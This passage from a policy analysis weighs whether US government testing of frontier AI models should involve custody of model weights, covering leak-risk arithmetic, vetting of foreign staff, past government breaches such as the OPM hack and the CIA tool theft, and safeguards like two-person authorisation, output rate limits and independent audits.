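The public wording doesn't make clear whether officials can only use a model or also receive its weights. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes a clause that makes "access" subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Those protections would make sense whether the government held a copy of the weights or only had an account on the lab's servers, since unreleased models are sensitive either way.

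Testing a model usually requires only sending it questions. In the classified tests, however, the questions are secret, so officials can't send them to a lab's ordinary servers. They would need to run the model on an authorised system, which could belong to the lab, a cleared cloud company or the government. If the lab has no such system, the easiest solution is to put a copy of the weights on someone else's. A voluntary test could therefore give the government custody of the weights.

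### What closer ties could cost

A second copy of the weights means more people can leak them. Suppose 20 lab employees can copy the weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stealing them or letting a spy in. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If a government copy adds 30 administrators with the same individual risk, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. Vetting would have to cut everyone's risk by about 60% to bring the total back to 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why vetting and custody should be judged separately. If officials vet the 20 employees without taking a copy, any reduction in individual risk brings the total below 2%.

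The agencies best able to protect a lab are also among the best able to steal from it. The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a red team's report describes how to get past a lab's defences. Mitch and colleagues expect some labs to hesitate to let government testers in because they fear exposing their intellectual property or inviting scrutiny. They suggest starting with open exercises in which the lab's own defenders watch and learn. A lab should also insist that testers disclose every flaw they find to it, because US policy lets agencies keep some software flaws secret for their own operations.

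Closer ties could also shut out foreign researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure overstates how many people a citizens-only rule would exclude, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Just Security also cites findings by MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent, that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. Figures for individual labs aren't public.

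Officials considered barring labs' foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June order after companies objected. That month, Anthropic suspended two models because of an export-licence letter from the Commerce Department, and its own foreign staff lost access too. Just Security proposes matching the vetting to the job. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models would also be asked about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move weights would face the closest scrutiny.

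Ordinary security clearances can't be used to vet foreign nationals, because they are for citizens. Mitch and colleagues describe a background investigation without a clearance, which could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority. They also describe a simpler check in which the lab submits names and the government returns a pass or a fail. A similar programme for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Officials would learn little from this simpler check beyond who holds sensitive jobs, although a list of those people would be valuable to a spy.

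Secrecy can also make security worse. Gekker and colleagues warn that when one lab discovers an attack or failure, others often don't learn of it until the same thing happens to them. If officials classified the details, warning other labs would be even harder. Outsiders would also find it harder to notice abuse, because they can't examine an unpublished framework or a redacted contract, and a court is unlikely to review an arrangement that neither side wants to challenge.

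### The government's own record

Several large breaches show how well agencies and their contractors have protected secrets that, like weights, a thief can copy:

| Disclosed | Organisation | What the thief or leaker took | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | NSA | Documents on surveillance | Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee with a clearance, copied them |
| 2015 | Office of Personnel Management | Background-check records on 21.5 million people | Hackers broke into its network |
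| 2016–17 | NSA | Hacking tools | Never publicly established; a group called the Shadow Brokers published them |
| 2017 | CIA | Hacking tools | Joshua Schulte, a programmer with a clearance, copied them |
| 2018 | A Navy contractor | 614 gigabytes on undersea warfare | Chinese government hackers reached an unclassified network |

The CIA case is the closest parallel to a theft of weights. An internal review found that staff shared administrator passwords, that the agency lacked effective controls on removable drives, and that it might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks hadn't published the tools. Snowden and Schulte had both passed government vetting. Hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea later used one of the stolen NSA tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

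The Office of Personnel Management case suggests that vetting can create a security risk of its own. If the government investigated every engineer who can reach a lab's weights, its files would list their debts, relatives and past troubles. A foreign service that stole those files would know whom to approach and how. In the Navy case, doing government work did not protect the contractor's unclassified network, and a lab would normally keep its commercial weights on that kind of network.

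None of this shows that labs would do better alone. Successful vetting goes unreported, and millions of cleared people have never leaked anything. Nobody has published comparable leak rates for cleared and uncleared companies. But the record is bad enough that a lab shouldn't assume a copy of its weights is safer because the government holds it.

On this evidence, threat intelligence, vetting and red-teaming are worth having, and a lab can get all of them while keeping the only copies of its weights. Protection against the best-funded states is harder. Gekker and colleagues suggest using the Department of Energy's national laboratories as a starting point for highly secure computing. Weights moved there might be much safer from China, but the lab's own government would control the building and perhaps the machines.

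### Protection without custody

Some labs already restrict their own staff in ways they could extend to officials. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. For a government test, the lab's system could block anyone from loading or moving the weights unless a named lab employee and a named official both approved. This would work only on machines the lab controls, because an agency with its own copy could change the rule. It needn't conflict with NSPM-11, which bans vendors from being able to disable systems the military depends on, because the military doesn't depend on a model that is still being tested.

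Officials' accounts should expire automatically when the agreed test ends. The lab should log what officials do with them, as Just Security recommends for employees who use unreleased models. If the officials' questions are classified, a cleared reviewer could keep the full log, and the lab could see only the account, the time and the amount of text.

The lab can also limit how fast data leaves the machine. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 30-day test could carry out at most about 26 gigabytes, or less than 3% of a one-terabyte weights file. That would still allow roughly 6 billion tokens of text, enough to help train an imitation of the model, which is called distillation. The limit protects the weights but doesn't prevent distillation, so the lab would also need a contract that forbids distillation and someone to check the logs.

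An outside auditor could examine both the labs and the government. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked audits of AI companies seventh for importance, and the agenda suggests that a joint government-industry board might oversee audits of security partnerships. The auditor would need clearances and a right to inspect the government's machines, including backups. If a board of officials and lab executives chose the auditor, both groups might prefer one who asked few questions, so Congress's audit office or an inspector general would be a better choice. Audits can also fail. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some approved scanners missed known flaws in payment-card systems, and the systems sometimes received certificates anyway.

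The government could also publish each year how many officials can query unreleased models, how many can administer machines that hold weights, and how many copies of the weights agencies have. Intelligence agencies already publish annual counts of some surveillance targets, so secrecy doesn't rule out this kind of reporting. A foreign spy would learn very little from the totals, but Congress and the public would learn whether government custody was still rare. An agency could keep its count low by having contractors administer the machines, so the figures should include contractors' staff.
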